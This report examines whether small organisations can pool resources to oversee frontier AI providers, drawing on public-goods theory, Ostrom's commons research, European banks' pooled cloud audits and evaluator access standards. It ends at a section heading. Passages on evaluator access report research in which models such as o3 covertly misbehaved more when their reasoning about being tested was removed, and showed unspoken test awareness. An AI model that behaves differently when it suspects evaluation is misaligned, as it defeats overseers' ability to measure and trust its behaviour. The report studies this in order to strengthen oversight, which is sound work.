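# Can many small actors jointly oversee a frontier AI provider?

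## What overseeing an AI provider takes, and why groups find it hard

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and only a handful of companies build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the main companies. These providers train the models and supply them to everyone else. All four are American or American-owned, so for most purposes their home state, the state whose law governs them, is the United States.

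The small actors in this report are the organisations that depend on the models, which are far more numerous than the providers and mostly much smaller. A ministry in a country of five million people may run its correspondence through the same model that a regional bank uses to check loan files and that volunteers use to maintain open-source software. None of them alone can make the provider open its records or change a practice. Each brings the provider too little revenue to matter, few employ anyone who could test a frontier model properly, and hardly any have legal authority over a company based abroad.

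Anyone overseeing a provider has to get access to what it does, judge it competently, report freely on what they find, and make sure the findings have consequences. Most of those who watch the providers today can do only some of these.

Outside evaluators test models or examine safety practices. METR, for example, measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Both have the competence that oversight takes, and some access. But Brundage and colleagues report that providers usually grant access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that providers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. So evaluators are only partly free to report what they find, and the provider largely decides what happens after a bad result.

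A big corporate customer has roughly the opposite set. It can impose a consequence by taking its money elsewhere, but it sees no more of the model than any other user and may not know what to look for. An academic who tests the public product can publish anything but cannot examine what is behind the interface. Government institutes come closer to the full set. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed between 2023 and 2025, and Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that providers fixed before release. Even then, fixing the problems was the providers' choice. Brundage and colleagues argue that for an audit to be effective, there must be standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them, and an auditor cannot supply either.

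This matters for pooling because the four parts do not all depend on the same resource. A group with money can hire competent auditors, but its ability to get them access to the provider, or to make anyone act on their report, depends on what it can threaten to withhold.

### What an evaluator can see

"Access" can range from a chat window to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people tend to lump together: how deeply the evaluator can reach into the model, how much the provider discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has.

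Access has three grades of depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen data). White-box access covers all the internals, including the activations (the numbers passing through the network) and the gradients (which show how each internal setting affects the output), and lets the evaluator train the model towards any objective. The paper combines these grades with information and time into three access levels.

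| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training and with filters switched off; chain of thought; system prompt; a summary of training topics and safeguards; at least 20 working days | Obvious weaknesses, and basic assurance for a minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of the safety filters, and a description of the provider's own test methods | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and whether safeguards survive a targeted attack |
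| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training, direct access to the filters, full internal test reports and data details; more than 20 working days | Hidden capabilities and behaviours that questioning misses, and whether the provider's reported results hold up |

The gain from each further level of access is easiest to see with a rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs to ask tens of thousands to measure that rate, while one who can see the word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. Fine-tuning access helps explain refusals. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may be unable to, or may be able to but trained to refuse. A little further training can remove the refusal and let the evaluator find out which.

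Evaluators have often had less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had access to it for less than a week. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose internals the provider keeps private. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and Charnock and colleagues offer their three levels as possible interpretations.

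A newer reason to want more than a question-and-answer interface is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When the experimenters deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the undisturbed model would have recorded the better behaviour without being able to tell that it depended partly on the model suspecting a test.

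Reading the chain of thought doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic's researchers probed the activations of the model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model put such awareness into words 0.8% of the time. Apollo Research earns its income from evaluations and has an interest in deeper access, but these numbers come from a provider or from work done jointly with one, and outsiders with black-box access could not have produced them.

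An overseer with full access to a model still can't see how the company is run. Harm can come from a model that the provider uses only internally, from stolen weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or from managers who overrule a safety team before a launch. No test of the released product would catch any of these. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They propose a separate scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which measures how far a reader can trust an audit without taking the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. One way to get this kind of internal information is through embedded evaluators, whose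 staff work inside a provider with almost the same access as employees.

All this creates risks and extra work for the provider. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Evaluators who serve several providers may carry know-how from one to another, and the provider's staff must support them while a release waits. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google funded, describe a stalemate in which providers restrict access for fear of leaks and evaluators go without the information they need. They note that some companies allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can handle most of the risk and that every frontier provider could offer AL2 today. However large the risks and extra work are, a provider will weigh them against the consequences of refusing.

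A group that wants oversight therefore has two jobs. It has to get its own members to pay for the oversight, and it may have to get an unwilling provider to submit to it. The two jobs can fail in different enough ways to need separate models.

### Paying for an audit that everyone can use

Suppose forty organisations depend on the same model. Each would gain 0.5 million euros from a competent audit of the model's provider, by avoiding losses and no longer having to run some of its own tests. The audit costs 4 million. Together the forty would gain 20 million, five times the price, but a member paying alone would spend 4 million to gain 0.5 million. In general, if *n* members each value the audit at *v* and it costs *C*, the group benefits whenever *nv* > *C*, but no member will pay for it alone as long as *v* < *C*.

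They could split the bill at 0.1 million euros each, and every member would be 0.4 million better off. But a member that drops out saves its 0.1 million and still benefits from the audit, while the other 39 each pay about 2,600 euros more, which they will hardly notice. Even if 31 members dropped out, the audit would still be worth buying for the remaining nine. Every member can see this and would rather be among the 31. This is called free-riding, which means enjoying the results of a joint effort without contributing to it.

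This is possible because the audit is a public good in the economists' sense. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) call a good public if non-payers can't feasibly be kept from enjoying it, or if adding one more beneficiary costs little or nothing. Paying members could in principle keep the audit report to themselves, which would restore the incentive to pay but give up free reporting. Non-payers would still get the larger benefit, because a provider that repairs a fault in its model usually repairs it for every customer.

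The economist Mancur Olson had made the general argument in a 1965 book. In a very large group, where each person's share of the benefit is tiny, usually nobody has a reason to pay voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. He and Zeckhauser then turned to alliances of states. The prospects are better there because alliances have few members, and some may be big enough to act even if the others don't.

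If one large member with *v* = 5 million joins the forty, it will pay for the whole audit and still gain 1 million, though it receives only a fifth of the total benefit. The forty small members receive 20 million between them and pay nothing.

Olson and Zeckhauser reach the same result with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, who face the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it alone. Once allied, each benefits from what the other buys, so each has more defence than it would have chosen to pay for and cuts back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the alliance's total falls to the amount it would have bought alone. That total is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none.

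They compared the theory with NATO's defence budgets for 1964. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Size and spending were only loosely related among the other members. Portugal, the second-smallest of the fourteen, spent 7.7%. The theory also allows an exception. If members want the shared good so badly that they put everything their allies save them back into it, the burden does not shift to the largest member. The authors think all-out war comes close to this case. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces multiplied.

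A rich sponsor helps small actors up to a point, but in the model the group still ends up with too little of the good, as well as a lopsided bill. Suppose a deeper audit would cost an extra 3 million and be worth an extra 2 million to the large member and 0.2 million to each of the forty small members, or 10 million in all. The large member declines because the extra cost exceeds its own benefit. The small members get a free audit, but its depth suits the large member, and in all likelihood it will cover the questions that interest the large member too. As E-IR, a website on international relations, summarises, critics of the alliance theory make the related point that the member that pays more can use the disparity to establish or strengthen its dominance over the rest.

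The member who ends up paying may also be poorly placed to do the work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies a version of the model to computer security, giving each participant its own benefit from a reliable system and its own cost of effort. When reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. A bank with a great deal at stake and no testing staff might commission an expensive audit, while a specialist institute that could do it for half the price waits because it has less to lose. Varian also found that a participant who moves first, by credibly announcing that it will contribute nothing, may leave the task to another, even one that cares less about the outcome and will therefore do less.

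### Making the provider say yes

A group that can fund an audit still needs the provider to let the auditors in. If the provider refuses, the group can hold out, which means its members jointly refuse to deal with the provider until it accepts their terms. The provider concedes when losing the entire coalition's revenue would be worse for it than the staff time, delay and risk of leaks, described above, that come with accepting.

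Suppose each member brings in 0.5% of the provider's revenue, and accepting the group's terms would cost the provider 3% of its revenue. The provider can ignore one member's threat to leave. Losing six members would cost it exactly as much as the terms, which is still not quite enough to make it accept them. It gives way when seven threaten to leave together, because it would then lose 3.5%.

That arithmetic is kind to the coalition. A provider that loses a customer also stops paying to serve that customer, so what hurts is the lost profit. If half of the revenue is profit, the group needs thirteen members instead of seven. Walking away has to be believable as well, and the members must get their work done somehow in the meantime. If every provider refuses the same terms, there is nowhere to walk to. (Lost revenue is only one form the threat can take. A body that can keep a product off a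 market can put much more than 0.5% at risk by itself.)

Suppose, though, that eight members who together account for 4% of the provider's revenue are ready to leave. Losing them all would cost the provider more than accepting their terms, which would cost 3%, but it can avoid conceding by privately offering three of them a discount of a fifth of their bills. That costs 0.1% of revenue per member, or 0.3% in total. The other five account for 2.5%, so even if all five leave, the provider loses 2.8%, which is still less than 3%. It therefore refuses the terms, and the five can either leave without winning them or return on the old conditions.

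Each of the three has a reason to accept the discount. If none of the other seven members leaves, those seven are still enough to win, so the member that left gets the discount and, later, the terms as well. If two or more others have already left, the coalition has failed whatever the member does, and the discount is all it can get. Its choice decides the outcome only if exactly one other member has left, and each member can tell itself that this is unlikely. This is the same reasoning as the free-rider's, except that the provider is now paying members to follow it.

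A larger coalition is much harder to break up with side deals. With twenty members, the provider would have to buy off eighteen at the same price before refusing became cheaper than conceding. With thirty, discounts for every member would cost as much as the terms themselves, so side deals would stop working. This assumes that members without a side deal would actually leave the provider. If they give up after the first few defections, the provider needs far fewer deals. A group can forbid side deals in its founding agreement, but the ban's effectiveness depends on members being able to see one another's commercial contracts, which are usually confidential.

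### Best shots and weakest links

The forty-member audit goes ahead if contributions add up to 4 million, whoever they come from. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many shared goods do not depend on the total. Some depend only on the best single effort. Others depend on the lowest, as when each person maintains one link of a chain and the chain breaks at its weakest link. Hirshleifer showed that free-riding causes a larger shortfall when the best effort decides the outcome than when contributions are added together, and a much smaller one when the lowest effort decides it.

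Finding a flaw in a model is close to the best-shot case. Once one team has discovered that a certain phrasing makes the model give instructions for a weapon, other teams add little by discovering it again. If a well-equipped evaluator is likely to look, the rest have good reason to wait, and if it then doesn't look, nobody does. But different teams use different methods and find different flaws, so their efforts partly add up. The group also benefits from a discovery only if the team that made it can tell the others, so free reporting matters here too.

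Free-riding in the best-shot case isn't always a waste, either. Varian summarises Hirshleifer's result as saying that it is generally efficient for the participants with the lowest costs to do all the work. A group that wants flaws found would do better to choose a very good team and pay for it together than to urge every member to do some testing. The group then faces the problem of raising the money again, which is hard, as the case of the forty members shows.

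Holding out can be close to the weakest-link case. If a coalition has exactly the seven members it needs, each has a veto, and the coalition is only as firm as its least committed member. Even so, theory predicts the least free-riding in this case, because a member who knows that the effort fails without it can't expect others to carry on. The forty could use the same approach for the audit by agreeing that nobody pays unless all forty sign. Any member that refused would then lose its own 0.4 million gain, so it ought to sign.

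But everybody joining is only one of the stable outcomes. If each of us expects the other to stay out, joining achieves nothing, so we both sensibly stay out. Varian finds a range of such outcomes, from no effort at all up to the level that suits the participant who gains least relative to its burden. He also finds that when the effort is harder for some participants than for others, a weakest-link system gets less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody for whom the effort is very burdensome. Extra members still help a coalition hold out if they are spare. A coalition that needs seven members is safer with fourteen, but it becomes more fragile if all fourteen must agree.

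Some experimental evidence supports the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three kinds of game, moving one after another, and reported that the results strongly confirmed the theory. They were trying to explain why people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

### How irrigators kept each other honest

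The best evidence on that puzzle from outside the laboratory comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that share a pasture, a forest or a water supply. Each user is tempted to take too much and leave the upkeep to others. According to the standard theory, such communities should ruin the resource or need a government to stop them. *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes communities that had preserved their shared resources for centuries without needing a government to prevent overuse.

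One of Ostrom's cases is Castellón, in eastern Spain, where the irrigators' book of fines for 1443 has survived. Farms took turns receiving water, and a farmer with wilting crops could save them by opening his gate early. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in total. The book records about 200 illegal takings, a rate of 0.8%. The guards surely missed some, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would be little over 3%.

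The farmers watched each other constantly, and they were not unusually law-abiding. Guards and farmers brought cases that led to 441 fines that year, more than one a day, for offences of every kind. Farmers brought about a third of the cases. The fines were typically a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once.

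Ostrom had to explain why anybody bothers to monitor, since catching a cheat takes effort and benefits everyone. She answered that good rules make monitoring easy or even profitable. Where farmers took turns to irrigate, the next in line was already standing by his gate and would see at once if his neighbour ran over time. Elsewhere guards kept part of the fines. In some Japanese villages, patrols protecting the common land could demand cash and sake from trespassers, and profited from this in the days before the harvest opened.

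The other puzzle is why fines of a few pennies worked, since they can't outweigh the value of stolen water in a drought. She argues that they worked mainly as information. Most people in these communities were willing to keep the rules as long as most others did. When someone was fined, they learned that people had noticed, and everyone else learned that cheats get caught. Keeping the fine small avoided making an enemy of a neighbour who had one bad week. Penalties rose for repeat offenders, up to banishment in the Japanese villages. She calls this graduated sanctions.

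Monitoring and graduated sanctions are two of the eight "design principles" that Ostrom drew from the long-lived cases. Others are clear boundaries around who belongs, contributions in proportion to benefits, and a say in the rules for most of those who live under them. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, reports a count by her student Michael Cox of 33 later studies that tested the principles. Of these, 24 (73%) were moderately or highly supportive and one was strongly negative. The chapter also notes that people in one-off laboratory games, who will never meet again, still tend to contribute an average of 40 to 60% of the ideal amount.

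Much of this applies to a group of forty organisations that share the cost of an audit. They could publish who has paid and scale fees to how much each member uses the model. A member that missed a payment could first get a reminder, then lose a vote, and be expelled only as a last resort. Members could also take turns running the audit, with next year's leader checking this year's work, in a role similar to that of the farmer waiting at his gate.

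Some of Ostrom's account applies poorly to organisations overseeing an AI provider. Expulsion hurts an irrigator because it cuts off his water. It hurts an organisation much less if the findings are public, as free reporting requires, so the group would need to reserve some benefits for members, such as early warning or a say in what the auditors examine. Ostrom's communities also knew each other's circumstances in a way that a bank in Lisbon and an agency in Tallinn will not. She also says, in the later chapter, that the principles are meant to explain why some existing arrangements last. Whether people organise in the first place depends on other things, including the size of the group, how alike its members are and whether anyone is willing to lead.

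Her evidence also concerns only the problem of getting members to do their share. The irrigators of Castellón had to restrain one another, but they faced no outside party that could offer some of them cheaper water to break their agreement.

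## European banks that audit cloud companies together

Unlike the irrigators of Castellón, European banks that wanted to inspect their cloud providers needed the consent of powerful outsiders. The effort began at Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange and owns subsidiaries with banking licences. Its developers started using public cloud services in 2016, at first for testing. To move anything important there, the company had to satisfy its financial supervisors. According to Tuffers's *Agile with compliance*, a talk by one of the company's cloud managers, the supervisors were sceptical but supportive. They said Deutsche Börse had to stay in control of whatever it outsourced, which meant having and using an unrestricted right to audit the cloud provider.

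The American providers were not used to full audits, which Tuffers says were "not compatible with their culture". A company with thousands of customers also can't show each of them around its data centres. One interviewee told Computer Weekly that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "would just not accept" customers turning up all the time. Tuffers says that auditing AWS (Amazon's cloud business) or Microsoft would also have been far too big a job for Deutsche Börse to do alone. Deutsche Börse is one of the largest exchange operators in the world, but Tuffers calls it "pretty small" beside either company.

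Workshops with the providers and the supervisor produced a solution, the pooled audit, in which several customers of one supplier carry out and pay for a single audit together. Deutsche Börse started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) in June 2017. The group tried the method on AWS later that year and completed its first full audit, of Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, in 2018. It had 39 members when it audited Google in 2020. Tuffers later counted more than 40, including Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks, and AWS reported more than 50 after its 2023 audit.

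The providers agreed to all this when they were trying to sell to an industry that could not legally buy their services for important work without audit rights. The group was still new, so its size can't be the main reason they agreed. When Deutsche Börse (2019) announced a contract with Microsoft that met the regulatory requirements, it said the contract would allow regulated work to move to Microsoft's cloud and that the two companies were setting new contract standards for EU finance.

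### Why banks join instead of waiting for others

European rules already required banks that outsourced important work to secure physical access to the supplier's premises for themselves and their supervisors. In May 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, let banks audit a provider jointly with its other customers instead of conducting their own audits, according to RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits*. CCAG started a month later. The EBA kept the joint audit option in its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, but has since proposed replacing them with guidelines for services other than information technology, according to TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA Guidelines*.

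The main law for technology is now the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 30, if a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The article also forbids other contract terms from hindering these rights and requires the supplier to cooperate fully with on-site inspections. The two sides may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

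A bank can't transfer its responsibility to the group. *DORA 252*, an official answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, confirms that pooled audits are allowed but leaves each institution's board responsible for approving the auditor, scope, method and frequency. Each institution must also keep the right to carry out its own audit.

These rules change the incentive to free-ride. In the slides *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, Deutsche Börse managers Girg and Bahnemann (2018) suppose that a separate audit takes 100 units of effort from each bank and 100 from the provider. Two separate audits then take 200 units of the provider's effort. If 80 of each 100 units concern questions that both banks share, a joint audit takes the provider only 120 units (80 for the shared questions and 20 for each bank's own).

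On the same assumptions, a joint audit by forty banks would cut the provider's effort from 4,000 units to 880. Each bank's effort would fall from 100 units to 22, plus the time spent coordinating. The figures are invented, but they show why both sides could prefer a joint audit, and why the provider has more to gain as more banks join.

A member of the forty-organisation audit in the previous section could drop out, save its fee and still benefit from the results. A bank that drops out of CCAG's audit saves 22 units, but it must still explain to its supervisor how it controls the provider, and its own audit would cost 100 units. Certificates and reports from the provider are cheaper, but under the EBA's 2019 guidelines banks should not rely on them alone over time for critical functions.

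The law also makes the side deals described earlier hard to offer. A provider could give one bank a discount for abandoning the audit, but the bank would then break the rules by running critical work in that provider's cloud. The members never had to promise each other to refuse such deals, because their supervisors had ruled out accepting them.

CCAG itself also stopped institutions from taking part without doing audit work. Its 2017 pilot had "crew members", who did the audit work, and "passengers", who helped develop the idea and set the broad scope. For the first full audit, the group allowed only crew members, and every participating institution had to name at least one auditor and one legal contact. Customers outside the group still benefit when a provider fixes a weakness the auditors found, because they use the same systems. That doesn't undermine the group, because its members must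 obtain assurance whether or not anyone else benefits.

### One audit from start to finish

CCAG and the provider first agree on a rough scope and timetable and invite financial institutions to take part. To join, an institution must already be a customer of the provider and have audit rights in its contract. The provider checks those rights and then waives parts of its confidentiality agreements so that auditors from competing banks can discuss what they see. The participants sign a separate agreement for that audit, rank the risks that worry them most and draw up a detailed plan.

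The banks limit the audit to what the provider controls, which Girg and Bahnemann call "security of the cloud". This includes the buildings, the hardware, the provider's staff and the software that keeps customers apart. Each bank remains responsible for its own part, such as deciding which of its employees can open which files.

The shared checklist is the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security measures published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. AWS reports that for the 2023 audit, the auditors chose areas including access management, the approval of changes, logging and encryption. They examined specific services, including the one that rents computing power to customers, and specific locations, such as the group of data centres around Frankfurt. AWS also held training sessions in Paris, Barcelona and London to give all the auditors the same basic knowledge of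 its systems. This probably made the audit better informed, but the auditors also learned part of what they knew from the company they were examining.

In fieldwork, auditors mostly compare what the provider says it does with records of what it did. If a control requires a manager to approve every grant of administrator rights, an auditor can pick a sample of administrators and ask for the approvals. The participants divide the areas among themselves, so a fairly small institution gets a full audit from a few weeks of its own staff's work. In 2023 they worked by video call, through a secure online portal, and on site at Amazon's second headquarters in Virginia.

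The 2024 audit ran from February to December. AWS says all the fieldwork took place on site, at one location in Europe and one in North America. The auditors also examined how AWS manages its own suppliers, whether it could reconstruct a security incident afterwards, and how easily customers could move their data elsewhere. Such audits can also be done remotely. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) describes Google's 2020 audit, which took about six months and was entirely remote. An audit manager at Commerzbank, which took part, said Google had been very open about its processes and live systems, and that the work had "reasonably" satisfied the members' individual risk assessments.

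At the end of the audit, the group writes down its factual observations, the provider checks them for errors, and the group sends the provider a final report. Each bank then decides what the observations mean for its own business, without a joint verdict from the group, and either the bank or the group presses the provider for fixes. At Deutsche Börse, Tuffers's team has to "chase the cloud service providers" until they fix what the auditors found. Tuffers says the arrangement works really nicely but gives no example of a fix.

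CCAG divides the work among its member institutions, and each pays for its own staff and travel. A bank may hire outside auditors to work under its direction, but under the 2018 rules the group did not appoint a firm on everyone's behalf. Because the group collects little shared money, it mostly avoids the problem of members who don't pay. But this arrangement requires every participant to have or hire auditors who understand cloud systems.

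The results go only to the participating institutions and their supervisors. A CCAG member that doesn't take part in an audit can still discuss methods with the others, but under the 2018 rules it can't see findings about the audited provider. This preserves the incentive to contribute but restricts free reporting, as the previous section explained.

The secrecy also leaves the public with little evidence about what the audits achieve. Most published accounts come from the audited companies. The AWS posts list the topics and quote the auditors' thanks, in 2024 for "exceptional collaboration", but contain no findings. Both sides also have reasons to want a smooth audit. AWS says the results help members remove obstacles to compliance and adopt its services faster, and the banks want to use those services. One clear change is that providers that had resisted a single inspection now undergo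 one every year. Only the participants, the supervisors and the providers know how many weaknesses the providers have repaired as a result.

### Where the legal push is weaker

Banks in London took longer. The accounting firm Grant Thornton and Glenn Bluff, a member of the City of London technology guild WCIT, set up the Cloud Pooled Audit Group in 2019. WCIT (2025) announced the group's first completed audit in January 2025, without naming the provider. According to notes from IIA's *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum* (2024), a meeting of the British internal auditors' institute, Grant Thornton had run a pilot with Google that cost much less than separate audits. The London group works with an accounting firm, whereas CCAG relies on its members' own auditors. Using a firm makes it easier for a bank with no cloud specialists to join, but it brings back a shared bill.

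South Korean institutions used a third arrangement. Google Cloud describes a pooled audit carried out for a group of customers by auditors from the Korea Financial Security Institute, which does security assessments for the financial industry. Google calls a successful audit "a critical requirement" for those customers to move to its cloud, so here too the provider needed the audit to make a sale.

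In the United States, regulators expect banks to supervise their suppliers but leave more to negotiation. Under federal guidance, a contract "may" reserve the bank's right to conduct its own audits, and regulators have acknowledged in a joint statement that some cloud providers may try to limit customers' security assessments. FSSCC's *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024), written for a council of more than 70 financial firms and associations, reports that the terms a bank gets therefore depend on its bargaining power. It also reports providers' complaints that handling unusual clauses for each customer is cumbersome. The council recommends yearly audit access for every customer and its regulators. But its paper is a voluntary reference tool, and it concludes that small and medium-sized institutions will keep struggling unless providers accept its recommendations.

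The council also thinks pooled audits can provide helpful information if the scope is right, but it wants each bank to keep the right to follow up on risks specific to it. The European rules already protect that right.

Common Cloud Controls offered cloud providers fewer benefits and put less pressure on them to take part. Citigroup and FINOS, a non-profit for open-source software in finance, launched the project in July 2023 to write one open set of security controls for services that the main cloud companies all sell. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, NatWest and other institutions joined, but The Stack reported that Google Cloud was the only large cloud provider taking part. No supervisor required the other providers to join, and they lost no sales by staying out.

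Banks can use a shared vocabulary for cloud controls even if providers ignore it. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) argues that institutions waste time describing the same controls in different words, and that a common set would make evidence easier to compare. The post only encourages providers to show how their own documents match the shared controls. A standard like this can make an audit cheaper, but it doesn't give a bank the right to conduct one.

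### Supervisors who inspect the providers themselves

DORA also lets the authorities supervise some suppliers directly. Every financial institution must keep a register of its technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities used these registers to identify the suppliers the sector depends on. The criteria include how much harm a failure would do and how easily customers could replace the supplier. In effect, thousands of institutions pool their information without having to coordinate.

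On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published a list of 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. One of the authorities acts as "Lead Overseer" for each supplier and may enter and inspect any of the supplier's business premises, under the European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022). As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of a service, a threat that no group of customers could make with the same force. However, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over the cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

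The 2025 list contained no specialist AI developer. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the 19 providers on it as cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of financial technology. Google and Microsoft develop AI, but they are on the list because of the technology services they sell to financial firms. In July 2026, Britain similarly placed Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under financial oversight (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026).

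At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that DORA's direct supervision could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) links this possibility to the financial industry's growing dependence on outside technology suppliers. In November, the European Central Bank had warned about reliance on a few American AI suppliers and advised institutions to map their dependencies and prepare fallbacks, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

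### Could banks audit an AI model this way?

The legal right to audit should extend fairly easily to AI providers, at least for banks. Whether DORA's audit clause applies to a technology service depends on the function the service supports. A bank that relied on a model to screen payments for fraud would normally need the same rights against the model's supplier as it has against AWS, but a bank that used the model to draft letters probably would not. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. It also reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said most current uses involve limited autonomy, so many of today's contracts may fall outside the audit clause.

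Contracts between banks and AI providers are rarely public, so outsiders can't easily tell how many include full audit rights. EU data protection law gives any business customer a right to audit a company that processes personal data on its behalf, but only to check how that company handles the data. A bank may also buy a model through a cloud company, such as one of Anthropic's models through AWS. Its contract is then with AWS, and its audit rights have to extend to Anthropic as well. The American council saw the same difficulty with cloud services and asked for access to the providers' important subcontractors.

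Most small actors, such as ministries or groups of software maintainers, aren't banks. Even if they copied CCAG's agreements word for word, they would still have no supervisor whose rules make a provider lose the sale if it refuses an audit.

Auditors could use the checklist to examine who can copy an AI model's weights, whether anyone approved a change to its safety filters, and whether managers followed their own release procedure. Bank auditors know how to answer such questions from records. Some of these checks cover dangers that, as the previous section explained, no test of a released model would catch. An audit group could start from the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025. It extends the alliance's cloud checklist to AI systems and adds a section on model security.

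A model's behaviour is harder to check against a list. An administrator's account either has an approval behind it or doesn't, but whether a model will mislead a customer or help somebody build a weapon depends on how people phrase their requests. There may also be no agreed rate of such failures at which the model fails the audit. The model may behave better because it picks up signs that it is being tested, as OpenAI's o3 did in the experiment described earlier. Responsibility is also harder to assign. If a model wrongly rejects a loan, the fault may lie in the provider's training, the bank's instructions to the model, or the combination of the two.

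Auditors could handle part of this by checking how the model was tested instead of testing it themselves. A control might require the provider to give qualified evaluators a set level of access for at least twenty working days before each release, and to record what it did about every serious finding. Bank auditors could verify both from documents and interviews. They would still depend on someone else to run the tests, and on that evaluator having had enough freedom inside the provider to find the important problems.

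## AI evaluators who set joint terms for working inside providers

Some organisations that test frontier models have joined together in the AI Evaluator Forum to seek independence from the companies they evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve members. They include METR, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the AI standards organisation Guidelight, and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. The members are small compared with the companies they want to examine. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands.

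The Forum publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines its clauses on independence. Under clause 2.2, the provider must not have had "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Under clause 2.4, the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, such as whether a competitor of the provider owns shares in the evaluator, or whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. An evaluator with a conflict of interest can therefore still meet the standard if it discloses the conflict. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

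The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, links to three early adopters of AEF-1: METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. METR's example is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which several providers shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each provider and then a public one. Although METR had adopted AEF-1, it still needed the providers' approval to disclose non-public information.

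### Why evaluators would agree on a minimum

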